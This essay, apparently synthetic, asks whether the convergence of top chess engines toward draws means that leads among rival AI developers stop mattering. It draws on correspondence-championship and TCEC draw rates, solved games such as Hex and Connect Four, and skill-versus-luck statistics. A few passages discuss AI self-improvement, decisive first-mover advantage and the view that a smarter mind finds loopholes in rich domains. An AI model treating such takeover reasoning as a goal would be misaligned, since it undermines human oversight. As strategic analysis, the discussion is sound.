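# Whether the convergence toward draws in chess and other bounded games carries over to open-ended competition

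## What is the argument from chess-engine draws?

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible moves and plays the best one it finds. The strongest engines beat every human, and when they play each other from the normal starting position they mostly draw. So do the top players of correspondence chess, a form of the game in which each side has days to think about a move and may consult engines. Some writers think the same will happen when rival AI systems, or the companies and countries that own them, all become very capable. They expect that each will be able to hold off the others, nobody will win, and it will hardly matter who was ahead at the start.

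### Ratings, ceilings and leads

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 100 points above the opponent should score about 64%, which could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred games, or 28 wins and 72 draws. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the engine Stockfish at 3700 and the human record, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, at 2882, which implies odds of about 100 to 1 in Stockfish's favor.

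Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Trade is not zero-sum, since buyer and seller can both come out ahead. Chess also has a game value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. The value of tic-tac-toe is a draw, but nobody has worked out the value of chess. Databases of solved endings, called tablebases, cover only positions with up to seven pieces, and a game begins with 32.

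Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, also takes chess to be a draw, and infers that ratings stop at about 4000, where a player can get at least a draw in any game. That would be a ceiling, a level of performance that no competitor can exceed. If he is right about the draw, the rating scale must have a ceiling because of how it converts rating gaps into expected scores. A player rated 1,000,100 should score 64% against one rated 1,000,000, but two players who never lose to each other score 50%, which corresponds to a gap of zero. The figure of 4000 is only an estimate. One of Friedel's readers extrapolated from the rising share of draws in engine games and put the limit nearer 3700.

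Saturation means that more ability adds little to measured results. It is a weaker condition than a ceiling because it can occur before anyone reaches a true limit. A spelling test is saturated if the whole class gets full marks, even if some pupils know thousands more words than others.

A lead is the gap between the best competitor and the next, and it can be measured in results, ability or time. A runner, for example, can be ten metres or two seconds ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI competition between two countries, distinguishes the capability gap (the leader's level minus the follower's), the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) and the catch-up time (how many months the leader could stop for and still be ahead). In the model, followers advance through their own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction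 of the gap each month.

As an invented example, suppose the leader gains 10 points a month. The follower is 30 points behind and gains 7 points a month from research, plus 3 from copying a tenth of the gap. Both gain 10 points a month, so the gap stays at 30 for as long as the leader keeps up that pace. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in about three and a half months.

### The argument in five steps

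With these terms the inference from chess can be written out so that each part is open to test.

1. *Ability in a domain has a ceiling.* Perfect play supplies one in chess. Outside games, the evidence that bears on this is whether results in science, persuasion and similar activities flatten out as ability and effort grow.
2. *Rivals approach the ceiling.* This turns on trends in measured AI capabilities, and on whether a flat trend reflects a real limit or a saturated test.
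3. *Near the ceiling, the rivals' results become equal.* Draw rates in chess and other games bear on this, as do the share of luck in contests between equals and the record of weaker players against superhuman ones.
4. *An early lead therefore loses its value.* The tests here are whether each gain helps to win the next one, and how long leads have lasted in science, automated trading and weapons.
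5. *The same holds outside games.* All the evidence from outside games counts for or against this step.

Chess supports the first three steps much better than the fourth. Every chess game starts from the same 32 pieces, whoever won the last one, so a player has almost no lead to lose. Carry-over, the extent to which an advantage won in one round improves the chances in the next, is close to zero. A company that wins customers this year, by contrast, starts next year with more money.

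Equally strong players also need not draw. If perfect play turned out to be a win for White, two perfect players would each win every game they played as White, and they would finish level without a draw if each had White equally often.

### Equal results, equal abilities and worthless leads

People who use the argument tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies the others: that results become equal, that abilities become equal, and that leads stop mattering.

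Players of very different ability can get equal results in tic-tac-toe, where a child can draw with the most powerful computer in the world. Equal results can also hide different abilities in AI. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a study of the public rankings of language models, uses "crowding" to mean that developers' overall performance becomes similar and "monoculture" to mean that their models become good at the same things. It examines whether crowding at the top can coexist with lasting differences in what each model does well. Where such differences last, the choice between models with the same overall score still matters a good deal to a customer who needs one particular skill.

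A lead can be valuable even when competitors are equally able. If two equally good laboratories are working on the same drug, the one that files its patent a week earlier may take the whole market. Conversely, a firm that is much more able than its rivals may gain little if they can copy each of its products within a month.

### Who argues this way

Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship and was worried by what it took to win. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with +2, and one of his wins was due to a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a decisive game. Edwards calls correspondence chess the canary in the coal mine for other professions, and expects accountants, doctors, artists, lawyers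 and taxi drivers to come under stress within a decade.

Edwards's claim is about results and livelihoods; he does not say that leads among the owners of AI will stop mattering. His explanation also doesn't depend on play having reached a ceiling. Correspondence players have become evenly matched because most of them can afford the same engines, databases and tablebases, and shared tools can have that effect in a profession at any standard of play. Edwards did not think the engines were perfect. In one game from the final, he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance a single pawn, as part of a plan he believed was too long for the computers to calculate. He had to abandon the plan because its next stage needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. Few contests outside games have a rule that protects the defender in this way.

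*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) presents a research version of the argument that doesn't use chess. It claims that the abilities of AI models will themselves converge, because returns to computing power shrink so much that even a company that scales up its models exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage in capability. The paper's model assumes a fixed-distribution next-token objective, meaning that the system learns to predict the next fragment of text from a source that never changes. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors on such a source, so there is a best possible score, comparable to perfect play in chess. The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks, and we can't infer from the limits of text prediction where that kind of training would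 stop improving them.

Another version of the argument concerns self-improvement. To shut out all the others for good, one AI would have to improve itself many times over before any rival caught up, so it must be able to double its ability in much less time than its head start. That looks hard if training a successor takes three to six months and the nearest rival is only months behind. Returns to intelligence also seem to be sublinear, meaning that a more able system improves itself faster, but less than proportionally. The evidence for this is circumstantial and comes from present-day training, where each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the resources that the last one did. And a leader that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several in alliance. The expected outcome is many AIs of roughly comparable power.

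This conclusion, that a lead of a few months will not become permanent control, is more modest than step 4 and leaves room for the leader to take market share. Sublinear returns shrink the lead by one measure but not by others. Suppose each system improves at a rate proportional to the square root of its ability, so that ability grows with the square of time, and one system has a year's head start. When the follower is one year old, the leader is four times as able. When the follower is ten, the leader is only 1.21 times as able, but the difference in ability has grown sevenfold and the lead in time is still one year. Whether the follower has caught up depends on which of these measures decides the contest. If growth is instead proportional to ability, as it may be for an AI that can turn its earnings into more hardware, the ratio never shrinks.

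Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* reaches step 4 with a shorter argument. It argues that anyone who does not expect a sudden takeoff should think of AI as they think of electricity, cars or stealth bombers, where a latecomer can "steal the tech and catch up". It grants that a lead might still decide a badly timed war. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, instead models how a temporary first-mover lead could turn into economic dominance.

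People on discussion forums use chess mainly as evidence for step 1. In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, Ted Sanders discusses AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess in less than a day and then beat Stockfish. He would bet his savings on it against all the world's grandmasters together. But it found no secret shortcut to victory, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and still lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. By analogy, he expects a superintelligence to design factories and fusion plants in ways engineers would recognise, because it too must obey the laws of physics.

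The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* adds that, because of chaotic systems, scarce data and hard computational problems, many tasks have no vastly better solution for a superior mind to find. Felten, on Princeton CITP's blog, thinks it plausible that designing better machines meets the same diminishing returns as chess. Both arguments concern how much any mind can achieve in the world. They provide little evidence of how a slightly better mind would fare against a slightly worse one, which steps 3 and 4 depend on.

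### Is chess a fair sample?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, replied to Sanders that the more complicated and poorly understood a domain is, the worse a weaker mind will do in it. He put tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence cannot beat a short computer program, at one extreme and a war between present-day Russia and the whole eleventh-century world at the other. In his view, chess is much closer to tic-tac-toe, so engines draw because the game is small.

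*Rich domain*, an entry from the AI alignment literature, defines this idea. A domain is rich when its known workings do not let anyone easily set firm bounds on what a player could achieve in it. The entry's scale runs from "logical" tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, in which only the moves on the board count, up to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because a player at an actual table can distract the opponent, offer a bribe or tamper with the board. On this view, the world may well have a ceiling, but one so far above present abilities that steps 2 and 3 never apply. However, the entry is meant for safety work, where it is prudent to assume that a smarter opponent will find a loophole, and the prudence of that assumption is not evidence that a loophole exists.

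Matt Clancy proposed checking this by comparing Go with chess. Go has a larger space of strategies, so if the self-taught program AlphaGo Zero found more that humans had missed in Go than AlphaZero found in chess, greater ability probably gives a larger advantage as the space widens. Another participant in the same discussion reported that AlphaGo Zero had found more. The best Go programs open with moves that people used to consider bad, such as early invasions of the corner, and human players have since adopted them. Chess players learned less from AlphaZero. They learned to push the pawn at the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about giving up pawns.

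The comparison favours Yudkowsky's side, though two board games are limited evidence. But Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, wonders whether even AlphaGo's famous move 37 was beyond human understanding, or belonged to a style that experts could absorb by revising their ideas. The surprises also show only how far humans were from the best play, and two Go programs near that level could still be evenly matched.

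One reply to Yudkowsky argued the opposite, that extra intelligence might stop helping sooner in a complicated domain. Both claims can hold for the same activity. In weather forecasting, a much better forecaster has a clear advantage when predicting two days ahead and almost none when predicting a year ahead. The same reply questioned the example of Russia, which wins so easily because it brings its tanks, factories and entire economy. It is far from obvious that 200 people sent back with only modern knowledge would conquer anybody. If the reply is right, most of the advantage in Yudkowsky's example comes from nine centuries of accumulated industry, and chess allows no such accumulation because every game starts again from 32 pieces.

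## Why do the strongest chess players draw, and do other games behave the same way?

The finals of the World Correspondence Championship show how results changed over seventy years as play improved. In each final, usually 15 to 17 players all play one another, and the games take years. The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the wins, draws and losses for the first 32 finals. Draws rose from about a quarter of the games in the early 1950s to more than nine tenths by 2019.

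| Final | Years | Games with a winner | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950–53 | 63 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10 | 1978–84 | 68 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 15 | 1996–2002 | 77 | 43 | 35.8% |
| 18 | 2003–05 | 34 | 71 | 67.6% |
| 25 | 2009–13 | 30 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 30 | 2017–19 | 9 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31 | 2019–22 | 15 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32 | 2020–22 | 17 | 119 | 87.5% |

Most of the rise came after the fifteenth final. By then home computers were becoming strong enough to help a correspondence master, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the championship, eventually let players consult them. In *Correspondence Chess*, an open letter to the federation, ICCF grandmaster Nickel links the growing use of computers to a draw rate of 80 to 90%. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the rate at around 98% in many tournaments.

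The dip in the draw rate after the thirtieth final is misleading. In the thirty-second, the player who came last lost 13 of 16 games. At most four of the other 120 games had a winner, so at least 96.7% of them were draws. The thirty-third final (2022–25) had 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins came about because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). Ten players shared the title, having drawn every game except the one against Dronov. The thirty-fourth final was 54% complete in August 2026, and every finished game was a draw, according to the 2026 edition of Tani's report.

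### Why better play removes the wins

A chess player has to be a long way ahead to force a win. A king and a single bishop or knight cannot checkmate a lone king. A losing player can also escape with a draw by stalemate, if they have no legal move but are not in check, or by repetition, if they can keep giving check forever. Sometimes a defender can build a fortress, a position that the attacker cannot break even with extra material.

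The draw margin is the largest advantage a player can hold without being able to force a win. Engines measure advantage in pawns, and the margin in chess is about one pawn. In Stockfish, +1.00 means that the side ahead wins half its games against an equally strong opponent. At that evaluation, the underlying model predicts 49.7% wins, 50.3% draws and no losses, according to the forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*. At 0.00, nearly every game is a draw.

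The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading contest for chess programs, put White's advantage in the starting position at +0.15 to +0.20 pawns. Engines' scales differ slightly, but White clearly starts well short of the margin needed to win. To win from there, a player needs the opponent's mistakes to exceed their own by most of a pawn in total.

An invented example shows how quickly wins disappear as players' errors shrink. In it, the margin needed to win is exactly one pawn, and White starts with an advantage of 0.2 pawns. Both sides' mistakes, added up over a game, shift the balance by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of one pawn. White then wins 21% of games and Black 12%, which leaves 67% draws. If both sides halve their errors, White wins 5.5% of games and Black 0.8%. If they halve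 them again, fewer than one game in a thousand has a winner, even though the errors are still a quarter of their original size.

In this example Black's wins disappear faster than White's, because Black starts further from the margin. Black's wins also fell faster in the correspondence finals. White won 399 games and Black 264 in the first ten finals, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 210 and 76 in the twenty-first to thirtieth, a ratio of 2.8.

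All this fits Friedel's view that chess is a draw. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports this as the general belief. The draws don't prove it, though, because they show only that today's engines can't find a forced win for White. The engines might evaluate a position as level even if White had a win that took a hundred perfect moves.

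### How engine tournaments still find a winner

*TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available* (Noomen, 2021) describes two matches between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. In one match the engines chose their own openings, and all 100 games were draws. In the other they started from roughly balanced openings; 96 games were draws, and each engine won two.

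To avoid draws, TCEC's organisers impose opening moves that favour one side in the superfinal, the 100-game match that decides each season. Both engines play each opening once with White and once with Black. Noomen, who selects the openings, found in 2021 that any opening Leela rated below +0.30 was almost certain to end in a draw. *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (Noomen, 2025) puts most of the chosen lines between 0.90 and 1.10, right at the boundary between a draw and a win.

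According to the chess news site Chessdom, Stockfish won the season 14 superfinal (2018–19) against Leela by 10 wins to 9 with 81 draws. It beat Leela by 35 to 18 with 47 draws in season 27 (2024–25), and a newer engine, Reckless, by 41 to 23 with 36 draws in season 29 (2026). Engines improved throughout these years, so draws would probably have become more common if the openings had not changed.

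Whether such scores show which engine is better depends on how much they vary by chance. The variance of the result of one game is *w* + *d*/4 − *s*², where *w* is the share of wins, *d* the share of draws and *s* the average score. At the season 14 rates this is 0.10 + 0.81/4 − 0.505², or about 0.047. If the games are independent, the variance over 100 games is about 4.7, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. Stockfish finished only half a point above an even score, a margin that luck could easily produce. At the season 27 rates the standard deviation is about 3.5 points, and Stockfish finished 8.5 points above an even score, or 2.4 standard deviations.

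The calculation by single games understates how clear the result was, because it treats the games as independent even though both engines play the same biased opening. A blog report, *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), counts 14 pairs in which White won both games. Its running score implies that Stockfish came out ahead in 21 of the 50 pairs and Leela in 4, and that the other 11 pairs consisted of two draws. If we treat the pairs as independent instead, the standard deviation falls to about 2.2 points, the same as in season 14, and Stockfish's margin is nearly four standard deviations.

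If all the wins went to the side the opening favoured, as Stockfish's model of such positions suggests, Stockfish won 35 of the 50 games in which it had the better side, and Leela won 18 of its 50. Stockfish, the stronger engine, therefore turned an advantage into a win about twice as often from the same starting positions. Leela did draw the last game of the match from two pawns down.

The order of the openings in season 20 happens to give more direct evidence, because Noomen had arranged them from least to most biased. Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games, and that Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and lost three. The engines would have seemed equal if the match had ended after 70 games. The numbers are small, but season 19 went much the same way.

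An opening that is too biased also hides the difference in skill, because each engine wins with the favoured side and they finish level. This happened with 2 of the 50 openings in season 21, compared with 14 in season 27. A small gap in skill is easiest to detect when the starting position is close to the boundary between a draw and a win.

This seriously qualifies step 3 of the argument, which says that rivals' results become equal near the ceiling. Top engines do get equal results from the normal starting position, but their abilities still differ. The better engine wins when the contest starts from an uneven position, as contests between companies or countries usually do. The engines are also still improving. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* describes each season's Stockfish as noticeably stronger than the last, though it also reports that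 the gaps between the top engines are narrowing.

Correspondence players have begun to distinguish among their draws in the same way. Nickel helped organise a tournament of 13 strong players and 78 games, which began in November 2025 and uses a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0 and a draw with equal material 2–2, but a player who ends a drawn game with more material gets 3–1. Another event uses TCEC-style openings, and one of the participants says in *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that they are glad to be in a tournament where 99% of the games will not be draws.

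### Do the draws depend on the exact rules?

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues tested nine variants of chess, most of which differ from the ordinary game by a single rule. They trained a copy of AlphaZero from scratch for each variant. Each copy then played itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move, with some randomness in the first 20 half-moves so that the games would differ.

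In every variant, the share of draws rose and White's advantage shrank when the program had longer to think. In ordinary chess, White scored 51.8% at one second a move and 50.8% at one minute. Without castling, the move that brings the king to safety behind its pawns, the figures were 53.3% and 51.3%. White's advantage was largest in Torpedo chess, in which pawns can advance two squares at any stage of the game. White scored 56.8% at one second and 54.0% at one minute. A score of 54% means that White's win rate was 8 percentage points higher than its loss rate, so at least 8% of those games had a winner.

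In one variant, a player who stalemates the opponent wins, which removes one of the defender's ways to draw. This variant was somewhat more decisive than ordinary chess, but Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who assessed the games, judged the overall effect minor because a defender can almost always hold the draw by other means. Letting pawns move backwards made the game more likely to end in a draw, since retreating helps the defender more than the attacker.

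How often a variant produces a winner also depends on the players. The first human tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, had a winner in 89% of its games. Humans playing an unfamiliar game make far larger errors than AlphaZero does, and these errors are large enough to turn a drawn position into a lost one.

These experiments also complicate Yudkowsky's suggestion that a weaker mind does worse as a domain gets more complicated. Tomašev and colleagues estimated how many different sequences of 20 half-moves AlphaZero would consider reasonable in each game. The estimate was about 2.6 trillion for ordinary chess and some 30,000 times larger for the variant where pawns can move only one square at a time, yet that variant was among the most drawish. Torpedo and no-castling chess had fewer reasonable sequences than ordinary chess and also fewer draws.

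When a player has many reasonable moves, many of them keep the balance and it is harder to go badly wrong, so more options can protect the weaker side. However, AlphaZero was playing itself, so the experiment doesn't test how a much weaker player would have fared. It does show that one can't tell from the number of options alone whether a game will produce winners.

### Games in which somebody must win

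In any two-player game that must end, involves no chance, and has no hidden information, either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Two perfect players will draw only in the last case.

| Game | Result of perfect play | Can a game end in a draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Draw | Yes |
| Othello | Draw | Yes |
| Chess | Unproven, probably a draw | Yes |
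| Connect Four | First player wins | Yes |
| Hex | First player wins | No |
| Go with half-point compensation | Unproven, but one side must win | No, apart from rare voided games |

Checkers has a history much like that of chess. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues completed a computer proof that perfect play leads to a draw. Since the 1930s, organisers of championship checkers have chosen the first three moves by lot to keep players from repeating the same safe games, which is close to what TCEC does now. Even so, when the champion Marion Tinsley played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, 33 of the 39 games were draws. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa announced a computer proof that Othello is also a draw with perfect play.

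In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid with seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988, showing that the first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. If the first disc goes into a column next to the middle, perfect play leads to a draw, and if it goes any further out, the second player can force a win. One misplaced disc can therefore turn a win into a loss, whereas in chess a single small error from the starting position almost never changes the result.

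Hex cannot end in a draw. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. One tries to connect the left and right edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the top and bottom. When the board is full, exactly one player has succeeded, because the only way for a player to block the opponent completely is to complete their own chain. One of the players must therefore have a winning strategy.

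The mathematician John Nash showed that the first player is the one with a winning strategy in Hex. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy required the hexagon where that stone already was, the first player could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so the first player would win too. Only one player can win, so the second player has no such strategy. The argument works for a board of any size, but it doesn't show which moves the first player should make.

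Hex players often use a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's opening stone. This discourages strong opening moves and makes the game fairer in everyday play. Between perfect players, however, the second player always wins under this rule, by swapping if the opening stone is a winning one and leaving it alone otherwise.

Go works differently because the players count points at the end. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties. Nobody knows how many points Black would win by under perfect play without compensation. If the margin were exactly 7, the choice of compensation would decide every game between perfect players, with Black winning at 6.5 and White at 7.5.

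When both players are perfect, the favourable side wins games like these, and a coin toss may decide who gets that side. Alternating sides evens out a long series, but a single contest has an outright winner. So even if ability in some field has a ceiling and two rivals both reach it, step 3 still needs a reason to think that the contest can end in a draw, or that the rivals will meet many times with the advantage alternating between them.

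### How much material can skill make up for?

In the games discussed so far, the players had equal forces, and the openings gave one side at most a modest advantage. In odds games the stronger player starts with a piece missing, which gives a rough measure of how far resources can make up for a lack of skill.

Tomašev and colleagues estimated the value of the pieces from AlphaZero's games of ordinary chess. A knight was worth 3.05 pawns, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. An engine that gives away a knight is therefore about three pawns behind, which is three times the draw margin. It should lose to any opponent who plays accurately, so its chances depend on how often the opponent makes mistakes.

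In January 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, played four games against the engine Komodo, which took a different small handicap in each, such as playing without a pawn or allowing Nakamura some free opening moves. Komodo won one game and the other three were draws. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played Komodo with an extra knight and won the match 5–1. Komodo would have beaten Smerdon in practically every game on equal terms, so his win is strong evidence that a moderate advantage in resources can outweigh a very large one in skill.

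But Komodo was not built for odds games. An ordinary engine chooses moves by assuming that its opponent will reply as well as it would. When it is a knight down, it evaluates every line as lost, and those evaluations give it little basis for choosing the line in which a human is most likely to make a mistake. Developers around Leela have since trained networks specifically for odds play. These networks avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games from a knight down. With more time to think, a human makes fewer mistakes and uses the extra piece better.

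The amount of material that skill can replace therefore depends on how error-prone the weaker side is, how much time both sides have, and whether the stronger side has learned to play against that kind of opponent. There is much less to exploit between near-peers, rivals close enough in skill that the outcome is in doubt. Between two engines of equal strength, an advantage of one pawn wins about half the games.

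## Does luck decide more of the outcome as rivals become equally skilled?

Between perfect players of Hex or Go, the only luck is in who gets the better side. In most contests outside board games, chance plays a part throughout. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin argues that where results depend on both skill and luck, luck becomes more important as competitors become more skilled. He calls this the paradox of skill and credits the idea to Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard biologist who wanted to know why no baseball player had hit .400 since 1941.

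### Gould's missing hitters

Batting average is the share of at-bats, or turns at hitting, that produce a hit. At least one major-league player averaged .400 or better in nine of the thirty seasons from 1901 to 1930, but nobody has done so since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941. Hitters as a group had not got worse. The American League's overall average was .259 in 1911–20, when three seasons had a .400 hitter, and .257 in 1951–60, when none did.

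Gould, in *Losing the Edge*, suggested that the gap between the best hitters and the rest had narrowed. To test this, he compared the five highest and five lowest batting averages among regular players each year with the league average. The top five were 91 points above it in the nineteenth century (a point is .001), 81 from 1901 to 1930, and 69 over the next five decades. The bottom five also moved closer, from 71 points below the league average to 54 during the nineteenth century, and later to the mid-30s. Their gap widened to the 40s in the 1970s, after the leagues had added teams and weaker players had become regulars.

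A modest narrowing of the spread in batting averages makes extreme averages much rarer. Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age* puts .400 at 2.7 standard deviations above the average in the 1920s and 3.98 in the 1990s. On a bell curve, about one regular player in 290 would hit .400 in a season of the 1920s, and one in 29,000 in the 1990s. Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, counts about 1,300 full seasons by individual players in the 1920s and 2,400 in the 1990s. We should therefore expect four or five .400 seasons in the 1920s, when there were actually seven. At the 1990s rate, we should expect about one every 120 years.

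Gould later gave two reasons for the narrowing in his book *Full House*, which CFA Institute's *Alpha and the .400 Hitter* (2020) quotes at length. Players copy any better method somebody finds, so after many years under the same rules they all play much the same way. The best players are also close to the limits of the human body, and the rest are catching up with them.

Only the second of these reasons involves a ceiling. *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (Miceli, 2005) shows that keeping out weak players would be enough to bring results closer together. In its model, a hitter's average depends on ability relative to the rest of the league. As an invented example, suppose ability ranges evenly from 50 to 100, so the best player is 1.33 times as good as the average player. If better scouting raises the minimum to 70, the average rises from 75 to 85, and the best player is only 1.18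 times as good as the average, even though that player's ability hasn't changed. Rivals' results can therefore move closer together long before anyone reaches a ceiling, so step 3 of the argument from chess could hold even where steps 1 and 2 fail.

### Separating skill from luck

Mauboussin explains the paradox with two jars of numbered cards, in an essay that Hedge Fund Alpha's *From the Vaults* (2013) reprints in part. One jar represents skill and the other luck, and a result is the sum of one card from each. If the draws are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

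variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

We can calculate the effect of luck on batting averages directly. If a hitter has a true chance *p* of a hit in each of *n* at-bats, luck alone gives their average a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a .270 hitter with 500 at-bats, this is √(0.27 × 0.73/500), or about .020. Such a hitter will finish below .250 or above .290 in roughly one season out of three, with no change in skill.

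For illustration, suppose skill has a standard deviation of .032 across the league. The variance of skill is then 0.00102 and the variance of luck is 0.00039, so luck makes up about 28% of the total. If the standard deviation of skill shrinks to .018 while the amount of luck stays the same, the variance of skill falls to 0.00032 and luck's share rises to about 55%.

Palmer estimated the real figures by measuring the spread of batting averages in each decade, calculating how much of it luck would produce, and attributing the rest to skill. In the table below, the spreads are standard deviations in points, and luck's share of the variance is calculated from them.

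| Years | Spread of skill | Spread from luck | Luck's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–10 | 30 | 21 | 33% |
| 1931–40 | 24 | 21 | 43% |
| 1961–70 | 22 | 20 | 45% |
| 1981–90 | 19 | 21 | 55% |
| 2001–10 | 18 | 21 | 58% |
| 2011–16 | 21 | 21 | 50% |

These figures fit Gould's account well, but batting average is only one measure of a hitter. Palmer notes that some players now accept a lower average in return for more home runs, which may explain part of the narrowing. On the measure he prefers, which combines getting on base with power, the spread of skill barely changed before the 1980s, and luck's share rose only from about 30% in 1901–10 to 41% in 2011–16. Among pitchers, the spread of skill nearly halved by the 1920s, but by the 1990s it had returned most of the way to its earlier level.

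### A higher standard is not enough

Mauboussin's short version, "more skill means more luck", holds only if the spread of skill shrinks relative to that of luck. If every competitor improves by the same amount, the variance of skill stays the same and so does luck's share of the outcome.

In many sports, the spread in performance shrinks as the standard rises. A review of Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation* in Advisor Perspectives gives his figures for the men's Olympic marathon. Between 1932 and 2008, the winning time fell by about 25 minutes, and the gap between first and twentieth place narrowed from 40 minutes to nine.

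Basketball is an exception. Palmer's figures for professional teams imply that luck made up 15% of the variance in wins in the late 1940s, 21% in the 1950s and 13% in 2010–16. Mauboussin attributes this to the wide variation among very tall players, according to the investment site Valuentum. Coaching can spread a better shooting technique through the league within a few years, but it can't make anyone taller, and there are too few very tall people for every team to have an excellent one. Palmer adds that a basketball team has few players, so a single star makes a big difference. In any field, a scarce input that rivals can't copy or buy may keep the gaps between them wide even as everyone improves.

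Luck can also shrink along with the spread of skill. In baseball, luck stays at about 20 points because officials keep the league batting average near .260, for instance by changing the height of the pitcher's mound. In chess, luck consists mostly of mistakes, which shrink as players improve, so strong engines draw instead of winning at random.

Gould's first reason for the narrowing also depends on stable rules, because competitors need time to find the best methods and copy them. In open-ended domains, the rules often change. A company that invents a new kind of product in effect starts a different game, which its rivals then have to learn.

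### One contest or a hundred

Luck's share of the variance also depends on how many contests we add together. Suppose each side's performance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 from one contest to the next, and the better side averages 0.2 higher. If the two performances are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The better side's average lead is therefore 0.2/1.41, or about 0.14 standard deviations, which gives it a 56% chance of winning a single contest.

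Over 100 contests, the better side's expected lead in total score is 100 × 0.2 = 20. The standard deviation of the difference grows only with the square root of the number of contests, so it is 14.1. The better side therefore has a 92% chance of being ahead in total score and about an 85% chance of winning more than half of the contests.

Halving the gap in skill generally quadruples the number of contests needed to be equally sure which side is better. With a gap of 0.1, the better side has only a 76% chance of leading after 100 contests, but this rises to 92% after 400. So luck can come to dominate single contests between nearly equal sides even while the better side keeps winning long series.

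Mauboussin and Callahan make the same point in *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (2020) with a roulette wheel that has one green slot. When a customer bets a dollar on red, the casino expects to make only 2.7 cents, and the result is close to a coin toss. Over a million such bets, the casino expects to make about $27,000, with a standard deviation of about $1,000, so it has practically no chance of losing money overall.

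The format of a competition can undo this. Palmer simulated thousands of 162-game baseball seasons with 30 teams whose skill varied as much as that of real teams. When the team with the most wins took the title, the best team won it 40% of the time. When eight teams went on to play-offs, the best team won only 22% of the time. The teams differed in skill as much as before, but the play-offs decided the title in short series, over far fewer games.

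These calculations assume that winning one contest doesn't help a side win the next, and that the luck in each contest is independent of the luck in the others. If the luck in every pair of contests has a correlation of just 0.1, the 100 contests are equivalent to only about nine independent ones (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1)), and the better side's chance of being ahead at the end falls from 92% to 67%.

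### Do good fund managers stay ahead?

Mauboussin's main example outside sport is investing, where about two thousand US stock funds compete in the same market and have to publish their results. If skill made a large difference, the same funds should keep doing well.

In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed funds that invest in large companies up to the end of 2025. Of the 334 funds whose returns were in the top half in 2021, only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected if every year were a coin toss. They take this as evidence that a fund that beats its rivals tends to do so by luck.

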